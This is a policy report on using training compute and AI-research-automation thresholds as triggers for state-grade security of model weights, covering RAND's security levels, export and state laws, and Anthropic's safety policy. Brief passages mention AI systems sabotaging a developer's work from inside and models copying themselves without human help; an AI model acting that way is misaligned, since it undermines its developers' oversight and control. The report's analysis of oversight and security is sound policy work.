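# Measures of Near-General AI Capability as Triggers for State-Grade Security of Model Weights

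## Model weights, security levels and the purpose of a trigger

A weight-security trigger is a rule that requires a developer to protect an artificial intelligence (AI) model against theft, to a stated level, once the model passes a set value on some measure, such as the amount of computation used to train it. Some triggers concern a single dangerous skill, such as designing biological weapons. This report covers triggers that concern general capability, meaning the point at which a model becomes so useful to an economy, an army or a research programme that a powerful state would make a serious effort to steal it.

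### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training, which adjusts them against very large amounts of data until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored as a file, which runs to terabytes for the most capable models, known as frontier models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is a common starting point for work on guarding this file. RAND, an American policy research organisation, based the report on published sources and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

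The weight file is worth stealing because it holds the result of everything the developer spent. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays none of that and, according to RAND, needs only two other things: computing power for inference (running the trained model) and the model's architecture (the layout of the network before training). In mid-2024, inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights themselves. RAND's list leaves out the staff needed to set up and maintain the servers, and the people with training expertise needed if the thief wants to adapt the model. Even so, the remaining work is small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues,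 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting the know-how behind AI models, compares stolen weights with stolen training methods. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file gives the thief a working capability at once, with no further research.

The low price per query can be misleading, however, because it covers only asking a stolen model a single question. A state that wanted the model to do the work of a large part of its civil service or weapons laboratories would need data centres full of specialised chips, so the value of the theft depends a good deal on who the thief is.

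The developer also loses control of a stolen copy. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to make RAND's highest security level available to American AI laboratories. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training that a developer added before release, and that the developer then has no say in who uses the model or for what. No one can recall the copy either. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

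None of this applies to open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, because guarding particular copies achieves nothing once a developer has published the model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades security by the attack it should withstand. It describes five classes of attack by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matches each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

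| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough resources of one such operation | Example measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside penetration tests |
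| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that hinder copying; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state attackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of defence |

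RAND defines SL3 as "a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". It groups the two threats because defending against either takes a similar investment. SL3 focuses on reducing the number of ways anyone can access the weights. Staff work through software that makes copying hard. One option is a server that accepts any code a researcher uploads but returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to extract. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the file is at least ten times smaller than the whole, since a compressed copy still performs decently and a fragment of a model may be enough. That reduces the time to a little under 30 years. The size of frontier models therefore helps protect them, and RAND warns that limits of this kind may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

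SL4 is "a system that can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". The top states can each run more than 100 such operations a year. These attackers hold stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about, so at SL4 RAND no longer trusts software for the most important protections. The developer keeps the weights in a physically separate setup, and hardware limits the data leaving it to perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. The four layers of defence must be independent, meaning the developer should believe that each would hold even if all the others had failed.

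RAND defines SL5 more loosely, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top-priority operations of the world's strongest cyber powers. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection except for production use, no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave that network in a month, and nobody works on the system alone. To serve customers, RAND proposed sealed hardware modules that could run and adjust a model but never output its weights, though it knew of no existing example. In mid-2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design based on proven technology that developers could start building with today, but its limited connectivity and fixed software restrict it mostly to national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

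This report uses "state-grade security" for both SL4 and SL5, although the attacker in an SL5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money. The same intelligence service runs both kinds of operation, and it presumably reserves the billion-dollar ones for the few most valuable targets. If so, a rise in a model's value not only increases the victim's loss from a theft but can also turn protecting the model from an SL4 problem into an SL5 problem.

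RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the details of SL3 and the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents its lists of measures as a rough calibration, not as a complete standard. A rule that requires SL5 therefore sets a goal, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer had met it.

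### RAND leaves open which models need which level

RAND does not assign models to security levels. It writes that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". Once a developer has decided which attacker to stop, the levels help it work out what that would take. RAND sets aside models whose weights are not worth securing. It says that assessing large-scale risk from models is a young field, and suggests that developers may in future match security measures to each model's assessed risk. It adds in passing that they might apply the measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet.

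Two years later the position was the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework conditional and let organisations decide what deserves protection. Their example is a company that protects its weights at SL4 and its research know-how at level 2 of a parallel scale, because it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

A trigger is the condition under which a model must be protected to a given security level. RAND's scale defines the levels, but others have to set the conditions. AI companies began doing so in 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published voluntary policies that tie safety requirements, including security, to what a model can do.

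### Why one level for every model will not do

Holding every model to SL5 would be expensive and would make development harder, though it would be simpler than using a trigger. Several popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings already fail RAND's SL3 rules because they need full access to the weights. At SL4, the widely used machine-learning software platforms would probably fail the required review, and the developer would have to put great effort into securing them or write replacements. The security team grows to about 100 people with a veto over product decisions. At SL5, a broken production system stays broken if repairing it requires connecting an outside device to the isolated network.

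Thiergart wants laboratories to reach SL5, but she judged that American security clearances take too long for the industry and that the strict division of information usual in secret government programmes would carry "prohibitive productivity costs". She listed as an open question whether a developer could keep serving a model to users at SL5. Some of RAND's experts thought better interfaces to the weights could prevent at least part of the lost productivity, and the experts disagreed most about the measures expected to hurt productivity most. But nobody in either source describes the burden of SL5 as small. Imposing it on a model that no state wants, or that differs little from one anybody can download, would achieve nothing.

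A uniformly low security level underprotects valuable models, and if a model's weights are stolen, later spending on security can't recover the copy. A developer that overprotects a model loses time, but it can relax the rules the next month.

This asymmetry favours caution, but it does not determine how much. Strict security is certain to slow research every day, while the theft may never happen. A developer that slows down while its rivals do not may also end up protecting a model that is worse than theirs. The asymmetry supports a rule that requires only light security for most models and moves to state-grade security somewhat before a model is valuable enough for a state to put its best effort into stealing it.

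### Weapon skills and broad value

There are two different reasons to protect a model's weights from theft. The first is that the model could give someone a specific weapons skill, such as building a pathogen or breaking into a power grid. Domain-specific triggers address this risk, and the question behind them is hard but well defined. Evaluators can compare how far people get on the dangerous task with and without the model.

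The second reason is broad value. Even a model with no remarkable weapons skill might do so much ordinary work, in so many fields, that a state owning it would gain on its rivals in industry, in military planning and logistics, or in AI research. Thiergart expected the stakes of theft to rise as models become able to replace highly competent human workers. She emphasized the point when AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, since each improvement might then speed up the next and the models would be among the world's most valuable resources.

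The two reasons call for guarding against different attackers. A single successful use of a weapon skill can do terrible harm, so a terrorist group with one rented server is a threat. RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations among the attackers that SL3 should stop. Thieves can exploit a model's broad value only by running AI workers on the scale of a national economy, which a criminal gang cannot do. The thieves who could are states with large data centres, or companies such states support. General-capability triggers therefore point towards SL4 and SL5.

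They also differ in how clear the harm is. Hardly anyone wants instructions for weapons of mass destruction to spread. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that the spread of broad capability improvements usually hurts the company that made them, but that its effect on society as a whole is highly contested. They are writing about research know-how, but the same doubt applies to weights. The case for state-grade protection of a generally useful model depends on a judgement about national advantage, or about the danger of powerful AI in unaccountable hands, and people can reject that judgement while still considering the model capable.

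The rest of this report is about broad value, which nobody can measure directly. A stolen model's value to a state depends on at least three things: how much better the model is than the best one the state could otherwise use, how much computing power the state can devote to running it, and how long the advantage would last before the state caught up by itself. The developer knows none of these well. The state's best model may be secret, its stock of chips has to be estimated from intelligence, and the time it would take to catch up has to be forecast. The developer is also uncertain about its own model, because companies take time to find out what a new model is good for.

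Rules therefore use proxies, things that somebody can measure in place of the value that matters. The main candidates are:

- training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model;
- AI research automation, the extent to which AI systems do or speed up the work of making better ones;
- time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate;
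- composite capability indices, which combine results on many benchmarks into one score.

### Five tests of a good trigger

A proxy for near-general AI capability can be precise and still be useless for deciding when to build state-grade security for model weights. Five questions help to tell whether a proxy is useful for that decision.

The measure should track a model's value to a thief, so a model that scores higher should generally be one that a state would pay more to have. The measure fails if cheap improvements make a model more useful without raising its score, or if the score rises because of skills that matter only in testing. A model's value also depends on what the thief already has. A score that made a model uniquely valuable one year may be ordinary two years later, once rivals and open-weight models have reached it. A trigger fixed at that score will then require expensive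 protection for a model nobody needs to steal.

One test of a trigger is whether the capability can be measured before the weights are at risk. That risk begins during training, because a half-trained model is already a file on a server. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights, and public release comes fourth, after training, research and internal use. If a measure requires the finished model and several weeks of testing, the weights will go through training and testing under whatever security the developer already had, unless a forecast or a default rule sets the security for that period.

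**Can an outsider check it?** RAND argues that a security process run entirely inside a company is a problem when the company's failure would harm others, because one team's peculiar view of the threat could have consequences far beyond the company. The same applies to the measurement that triggers the process. A regulator, an auditor or a rival considering the same commitment needs a way to confirm the number without taking the developer's word for it. Numbers drawn from accounts and hardware records are easier to confirm than a judgement about how much faster a company's researchers now work.

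A developer has a motive to game the trigger, since crossing the threshold brings restrictions that its researchers will hate. It might test the model with weak settings, divide one training run into two on paper, or interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour. This can happen without bad faith, because people who expect to lose their favourite tools will find honest reasons to doubt the test. When high scores impress investors, the developer also has a motive to report them, and it may then announce a capability in its marketing and dispute it in its security review.

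A trigger should give developers enough warning to build the security it calls for. RAND expected that some SL5 work could take years, and advised developers who must move up several security levels quickly to start the slowest items early, alongside the easier ones. In May 2025, Thiergart, whose group aimed to make SL5 available within three years, thought the work really needed to take one or two years and was already about three years late. This lead time, from the decision to build to a working system, determines where the trigger value must be set.

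If the measure grows exponentially, work on the security may have to begin when the measure is far below the level that justifies it. Suppose that the measure doubles every *d* months, that the security takes *L* months to build, and that a model becomes worth a state's best effort to steal at a value *V*. Work must then begin when the measure reaches *V* / 2^(*L*/*d*). With a doubling time of six months, that is one sixteenth of *V* for a lead time of two years and one sixty-fourth for three years. A model at that point is not nearly worth stealing at such expense, and the people asking for the money have only a trend line as evidence. One way to reduce the problem is to use two values, a low one at which construction starts and a higher one at which the protection must be working. A false alarm at the low value then wastes money on construction but does not hamper the research.

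The five demands conflict. Training compute is known early, because a developer has to plan for it, but it is an input and only a weak indicator of what the resulting model can do. Evidence that a model has actually sped up research is much more closely tied to the model's value, but it becomes available late and comes from inside the company.

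## Training compute as a trigger

Most laws that set a numerical threshold for advanced AI models base it on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One operation is usually a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The legal thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which only very large training runs reach.

### How to count training compute

For language models, a short formula gives a close estimate of the main training run:

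C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out the reasoning in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes through the model, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each weight should change takes about four more. In many recent models, a token passes through only part of the network, so N counts only the parameters that a given token uses (the active parameters) rather than all those in the weight file.

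For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 4 per cent below 10^26, and another 1.7 trillion tokens would take the model over the line.

Someone who knows neither N nor D can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed achieved and the length of the run. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent of that peak. Training the example model would then take about 93 days and, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, cost about $130 million.

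The main training run uses only part of the compute that goes into a model. Developers also fine-tune the model on example answers and put it through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. They may also use another model to write synthetic training data for the new one. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. The table adds these stages to the example, with assumed amounts.

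| Stage | Assumed amount | FLOP per parameter per token | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 40 trillion tokens | 6 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 100 billion tokens | 6 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 trillion tokens, generated and learned from | 8 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Writing synthetic data | 10 trillion tokens, from a model of the same size | 2 | 8 × 10^24 |

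The total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning hardly changes the result, but either reinforcement learning or synthetic data alone can push this model past 10^26 FLOP. If the developer discards nine out of ten synthetic tokens for poor quality, generating the data takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost as much as the main run.

Whether a rule applies can depend on how it defines training compute. The European Union's AI Act counts synthetic data generation along with the main run and fine-tuning. California's law counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data. The American export rule of 2025 counted later training but excluded the collection and curation of training data, so a developer could have argued that generating synthetic data was a form of collection and so did not count.

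### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, used training compute to decide which model weights to control. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with exports of advanced chips. It also added an entry to the export control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies needed a licence to send these weights to any foreign country. The control also covered weights trained abroad if the chips were made with American technology.

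The bureau justified controlling weights on grounds similar to RAND's, arguing that a model's architecture is easier to obtain than the weights and that a single leak of the weights would be very hard to contain. It added that a hostile state could not train weights of its own without thousands of advanced chips.

To decide which weights mattered, the bureau consulted technical experts across the government and settled on compute as "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, and a general consensus that more compute gives a better model when the architecture stays the same. It also noted, as a practical advantage, that developers fix a compute budget before training begins. The bureau presented the choice as provisional and promised to consider better measures of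 capability as they appeared.

The bureau chose 10^26 based on both how dangerous models would be and whether controlling their weights could still help. Government experts agreed that the next generation of models, trained with about that much compute, would make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security. The bureau reported that models below the threshold already showed concerning capabilities, but it did not control them because their weights were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so a control would have achieved nothing.

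A threshold chosen for that reason has to change as the technology spreads. The bureau planned for this with chips, since the same rule limited how much computing power approved foreign data-centre companies could hold in each country and scheduled that limit to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, to keep pace with the expected growth of the clusters that train the largest models. The 10^26 threshold had no such schedule and could change only through the rule's treatment of open-weight models.

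### Open models and the moving floor

The rule did not control open-weight models. The bureau knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for now.

The first exemption protected people who adapt open models. Someone who trained published weights further could keep the result private and avoid the control if the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best open one, whichever was higher. It would be 2.5 × 10^25 operations if that compute was 10^26, and 10^26 if it was 4 × 10^26. Even the minimum was generous, since 2 × 10^25 operations is enough to train a model with 400 billion active parameters on another 8 trillion tokens.

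The rule also used the same reference number to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one, because nobody has a reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 or the reference number, whichever was higher. This made the compute rule depend partly on measured capability, because finding the best open model required "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to make that judgement, though exporters could also classify their own models.

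The bureau described the exemption as covering closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the text of the control compared numbers of operations. This was a weakness because, as training methods improve, matching a given open model takes fewer operations, so the reference number falls. A developer that had used 1.5 × 10^26 operations inefficiently could have needed a licence to export a model worse than a freely available one.

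### What the rule required for storing weights

The rule divided the world into three groups. The most trusted group consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could hold controlled weights in almost any country under a licence exception, but not in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. They had to put specific security measures in place before storing weights outside the trusted group. The bureau gave them until January 2026, eight months longer than it allowed for most of the rule. Other companies needed a licence, which the bureau would refuse by default.

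These conditions applied to weights abroad. The rule did not require developers to protect weights kept on servers in the United States, although foreign intelligence services had just as much reason to steal them there. Nor did it restrict access through a website or programming interface, which lets a customer use the model without receiving a copy. The rule controlled where weights could go, which is only part of what a weight-security trigger has to do.

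### How the rule ended

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements would have applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security now argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Neither objection concerned whether compute was a good measure of a model.

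The formal end took another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that the bureau sent a rescinding rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. By then the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, was already examining the case. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May, found that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect even though the department had told its staff not to enforce it. The control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, stayed in the regulations for more than a year without binding anyone in practice.

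It is now gone from the regulations as well. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also removes the licence exception tied to secure storage and the provision on foreign-trained weights. The replacement covers chips and access to them, and does not require anyone to guard weights. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide computing power above a set amount to companies from China and other embargoed countries. This may slow a rival's training programme, and it limits the computing power such companies could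 rent to run a stolen model.

### State and European laws

The laws that still use training compute to decide who must protect model weights come from American states and the European Union. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, they apply domestically.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its weight-security duty applies only to developers of these models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law sets no security level, so each developer decides how strong its defences should be.

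New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these at a cost of more than $5 million, and it required protection that took "sophisticated actors" into account. Later amendments brought the Act largely into line with California's, including the $500 million revenue test. Illinois' SB 315 also uses compute to help determine who must protect weights.

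The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue has little to do with the risk of theft, because a foreign intelligence service would want the weights of a leading model regardless of the developer's sales. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could train one of the best models in the world and have no duty under California's law to secure its weights.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole European market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence. Developers of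 models classed as posing systemic risk must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet this duty. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, an exemption similar to the Diffusion Rule's.

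| Rule | Compute | Revenue test | Weight-security duty | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | 10^26 or more | None | Licence for exports; security measures for storage abroad | Countries and users of concern |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework for securing unreleased weights | Internal or external parties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | Close to California's | Close to California's |
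| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Over 10^25 (presumption) | None | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Non-state outsiders, insiders, others the developer expects |

No law in the table requires a developer operating in its home country to withstand attacks by a leading state. The EU Code explicitly names roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3. It covers state attackers only if the developer expects them, and the developer has a motive not to. Under these laws, passing a compute threshold requires the developer to have some security and describe it, which is far short of SL4 or SL5.

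### Early to know and hard to hide

Training compute has several practical advantages as a trigger. For example, a developer plans the size of a run in advance, so it can have security in place from the first day of training.

Outsiders with access to the records can also check the compute figure. A run on 30,000 chips leaves traces in purchase orders, electricity bills and cloud contracts, which an auditor can compare with the developer's count. A developer could still divide one run into two on paper to stay under the threshold, but a law that adds later training to the original total, as California's does, mostly prevents this.

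A compute trigger gives enough warning to raise a model's security before it is trained, but not enough to build SL5 from nothing. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, Epoch AI, 2024) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown at that rate since 2010. At 4.5 times a year, compute grows about ninetyfold in three years. A developer that needs three years to build SL5, and wants it ready for its first 10^28 FLOP model, would have to start when its largest model uses about 10^26 FLOP.

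### Where compute and value come apart

The main weakness of a compute trigger is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain per year. If this continues, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations will take 10^26 / 3^*t* operations after *t* years. That is about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, and it falls below the European threshold shortly afterwards.

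How much it matters that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date depends on the reason for protecting the model. For weapon skills it is harmful, because instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous no matter how little compute it takes to train a model that can write them. It matters less if the reason is the model's broad value, which fades as rivals catch up, so leaving a model unprotected does little harm when it only matches the best models of two years ago.

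When one developer keeps its improvements to itself, its model may be much more valuable than its training compute suggests, and a state could not easily train an equal. This makes it difficult to use compute as a trigger for general capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of the problem when it chose compute, writing that proprietary advances were letting closed developers produce more capable models than open ones from the same computational resources. The gap between open and closed models is partly due to methods, which a count of operations does not measure.

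Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can also produce a capable model that falls below a compute threshold. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) described fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its large reasoning model, R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, against 63.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even if each example ran to 10,000 tokens, one pass through the data would have taken only about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than one part in 60,000 of the 10^26 threshold. Counting only the smaller model's own training would miss such models, because most of the compute went into training the larger one. New York's original text covered models made this way.

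A developer can also raise performance after training by letting the model spend more compute on each question. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), the announcement of the o1 model, reports that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt at each, and 93 per cent when a scoring program picked the best of 1,000 attempts. The weights and training compute were the same in both cases. A thief with enough chips could do the same with stolen weights, and so get better performance from them than their training compute suggests.

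Because of these trends, a more capable model may already have been trained with less compute than a weaker one. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI (2025) argued in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* that GPT-5 probably took less compute in total, because OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not published a figure for either model. If it is right, a trigger set between the two would have required strict protection for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5.

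Outsiders can't tell how common such reversals are, because the leading companies have stopped reporting how much compute they use and public estimates are lacking for the closed frontier models of 2026. An auditor with access to a company's records could still calculate the compute used. A rival, journalist or allied government without that access has to trust the developer, which removes much of the advantage compute was supposed to have over softer measures.

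### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker (2024), a machine-learning researcher, concluded in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for thresholds like these to work well. Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of the evidence but want to use the thresholds differently. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute should serve as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, but should not by itself determine what the developer has to do about them. On this view, GPT-4.5 would have been a harmless false alarm, since tests would have shown how capable it was and its protection could have been based on the results.

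The reply is convincing about false alarms. Testing a model costs far less than years of work at SL5, so the filter can be set well below the level at which anyone expects state-grade security to be necessary. But the reply does not address capable models that stay below the filter because of better methods or distillation. To catch them, a government can lower the threshold every year or two, which would mean testing many more ordinary models, or it can keep the power to designate a model on other evidence, as the European Commission has.

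A filter that only prompts an examination also does not protect the weights during training and testing. To protect them then, any run expected to cross the compute threshold would need a provisional security level from the start, which test results could later raise or relax. The Diffusion Rule came closest to this because its conditions depended only on the operation count, but they applied only once the weights had left the country.

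## Research automation thresholds in company safety policies

The companies building the leading models publish safety policies that list abilities a model might develop and attach precautions to each. Most of these abilities are weapon skills. The one closest to general capability is automating AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for it, but they disagree about how much security a model past the threshold needs.

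### Why AI research stands in for broad value

A model that is good at AI research helps build its own successor, which may be better at engine design, logistics, code-breaking and AI research itself. A state that stole such a model would gain the model's current skills and a faster way to catch up with its developer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers any model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests only for AI research because faster progress there could soon produce the capabilities it worries about in the other fields. Google DeepMind has similarly argued that someone with enough computing power and unrestricted access to such a model could quickly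 reach capabilities far beyond the others on its list.

Anthropic also considers AI research easier to assess than work in other fields, and likely to suit the current strengths of AI systems. An AI company employs the people whose work the model might take over, so it has realistic tasks, experts who can grade the results, and a record of how long the work used to take. It has nothing comparable for weapons research or reactor design, where an experiment can take years.

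The proxy can still miss models that could be very valuable to a state, such as one that plans military supply lines or sifts intercepted messages far better than human analysts but is no good at AI research. It can also overstate what a particular thief would gain. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a thief needs computing power both to run the automated researchers and to carry out their experiments. A state with few advanced chips may gain less from a stolen research model than from one that does ordinary office work well.

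### Anthropic's thresholds of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. In the early versions, Anthropic promised to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passed a capability threshold. The first threshold for autonomy concerned a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the levels it had considered, did not justify stricter safeguards, and it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains in its change log that such models might bring advances faster than Anthropic could evaluate their risks, and might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

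In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, when it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. A model at this level needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. The standard did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically or, from May 2025, employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Excluding these employees made ASL-3 weaker in one important respect than RAND's SL3, which is supposed to cover insiders.

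This was a modest level of protection for a model that could replace junior researchers. Anthropic justified this when it narrowed the standard in May, saying that the dangers it associated with AI R&D-4 generally did not involve theft. It was worried about AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside. The lower threshold was therefore mostly a trigger for controlling the model, although it came with a security standard.

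The upper threshold, AI R&D-5, was much closer to a trigger for state-grade security. It was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in compute with improvements in method, expressed as the increase in compute that would have produced the same gain in performance. Anthropic estimated the average yearly growth between 2018 and 2024 as follows:

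4.2 (more compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 35 × 35, or 1,225, in two years, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The threshold was an actual or projected increase of that size in a single year, for the most capable model in the world. The factor of 3 for improvements after training was an informal estimate, and squaring the total magnifies any error in it. If the true factor was 2, the yearly growth was about 24-fold and the threshold should have been about 550.

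For models at the AI R&D-5 threshold, Anthropic required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect the weights against theft by states, and it expected that something stricter might be necessary. It had not yet written the ASL-4 standard, but it promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it.

Version 2.2 also had an early checkpoint. When a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, and would begin testing for the full research thresholds. This resembles the two-value design described earlier, but the checkpoint triggered security work only for ASL-3. The policy had no similar checkpoint for ASL-4 security, which would presumably take much longer to build.

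### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.0, a model crosses the research threshold when the company determines that it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". AI R&D-5 in version 2.2 required the same amount of acceleration, but applied it to the growth of the world's best model rather than to what a particular model could do.

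Anthropic removed the threshold for entry-level research, leaving its policy with no research automation threshold below a doubling of the pace of progress. The removed threshold's main concern is now covered by a separate entry on sabotage, which applies to AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible, but it did not add any.

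Within weeks, readers had noticed that doubling the rate of progress, in the new wording, could mean either that AI systems improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of improvement in AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of its researchers. It called this a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy.

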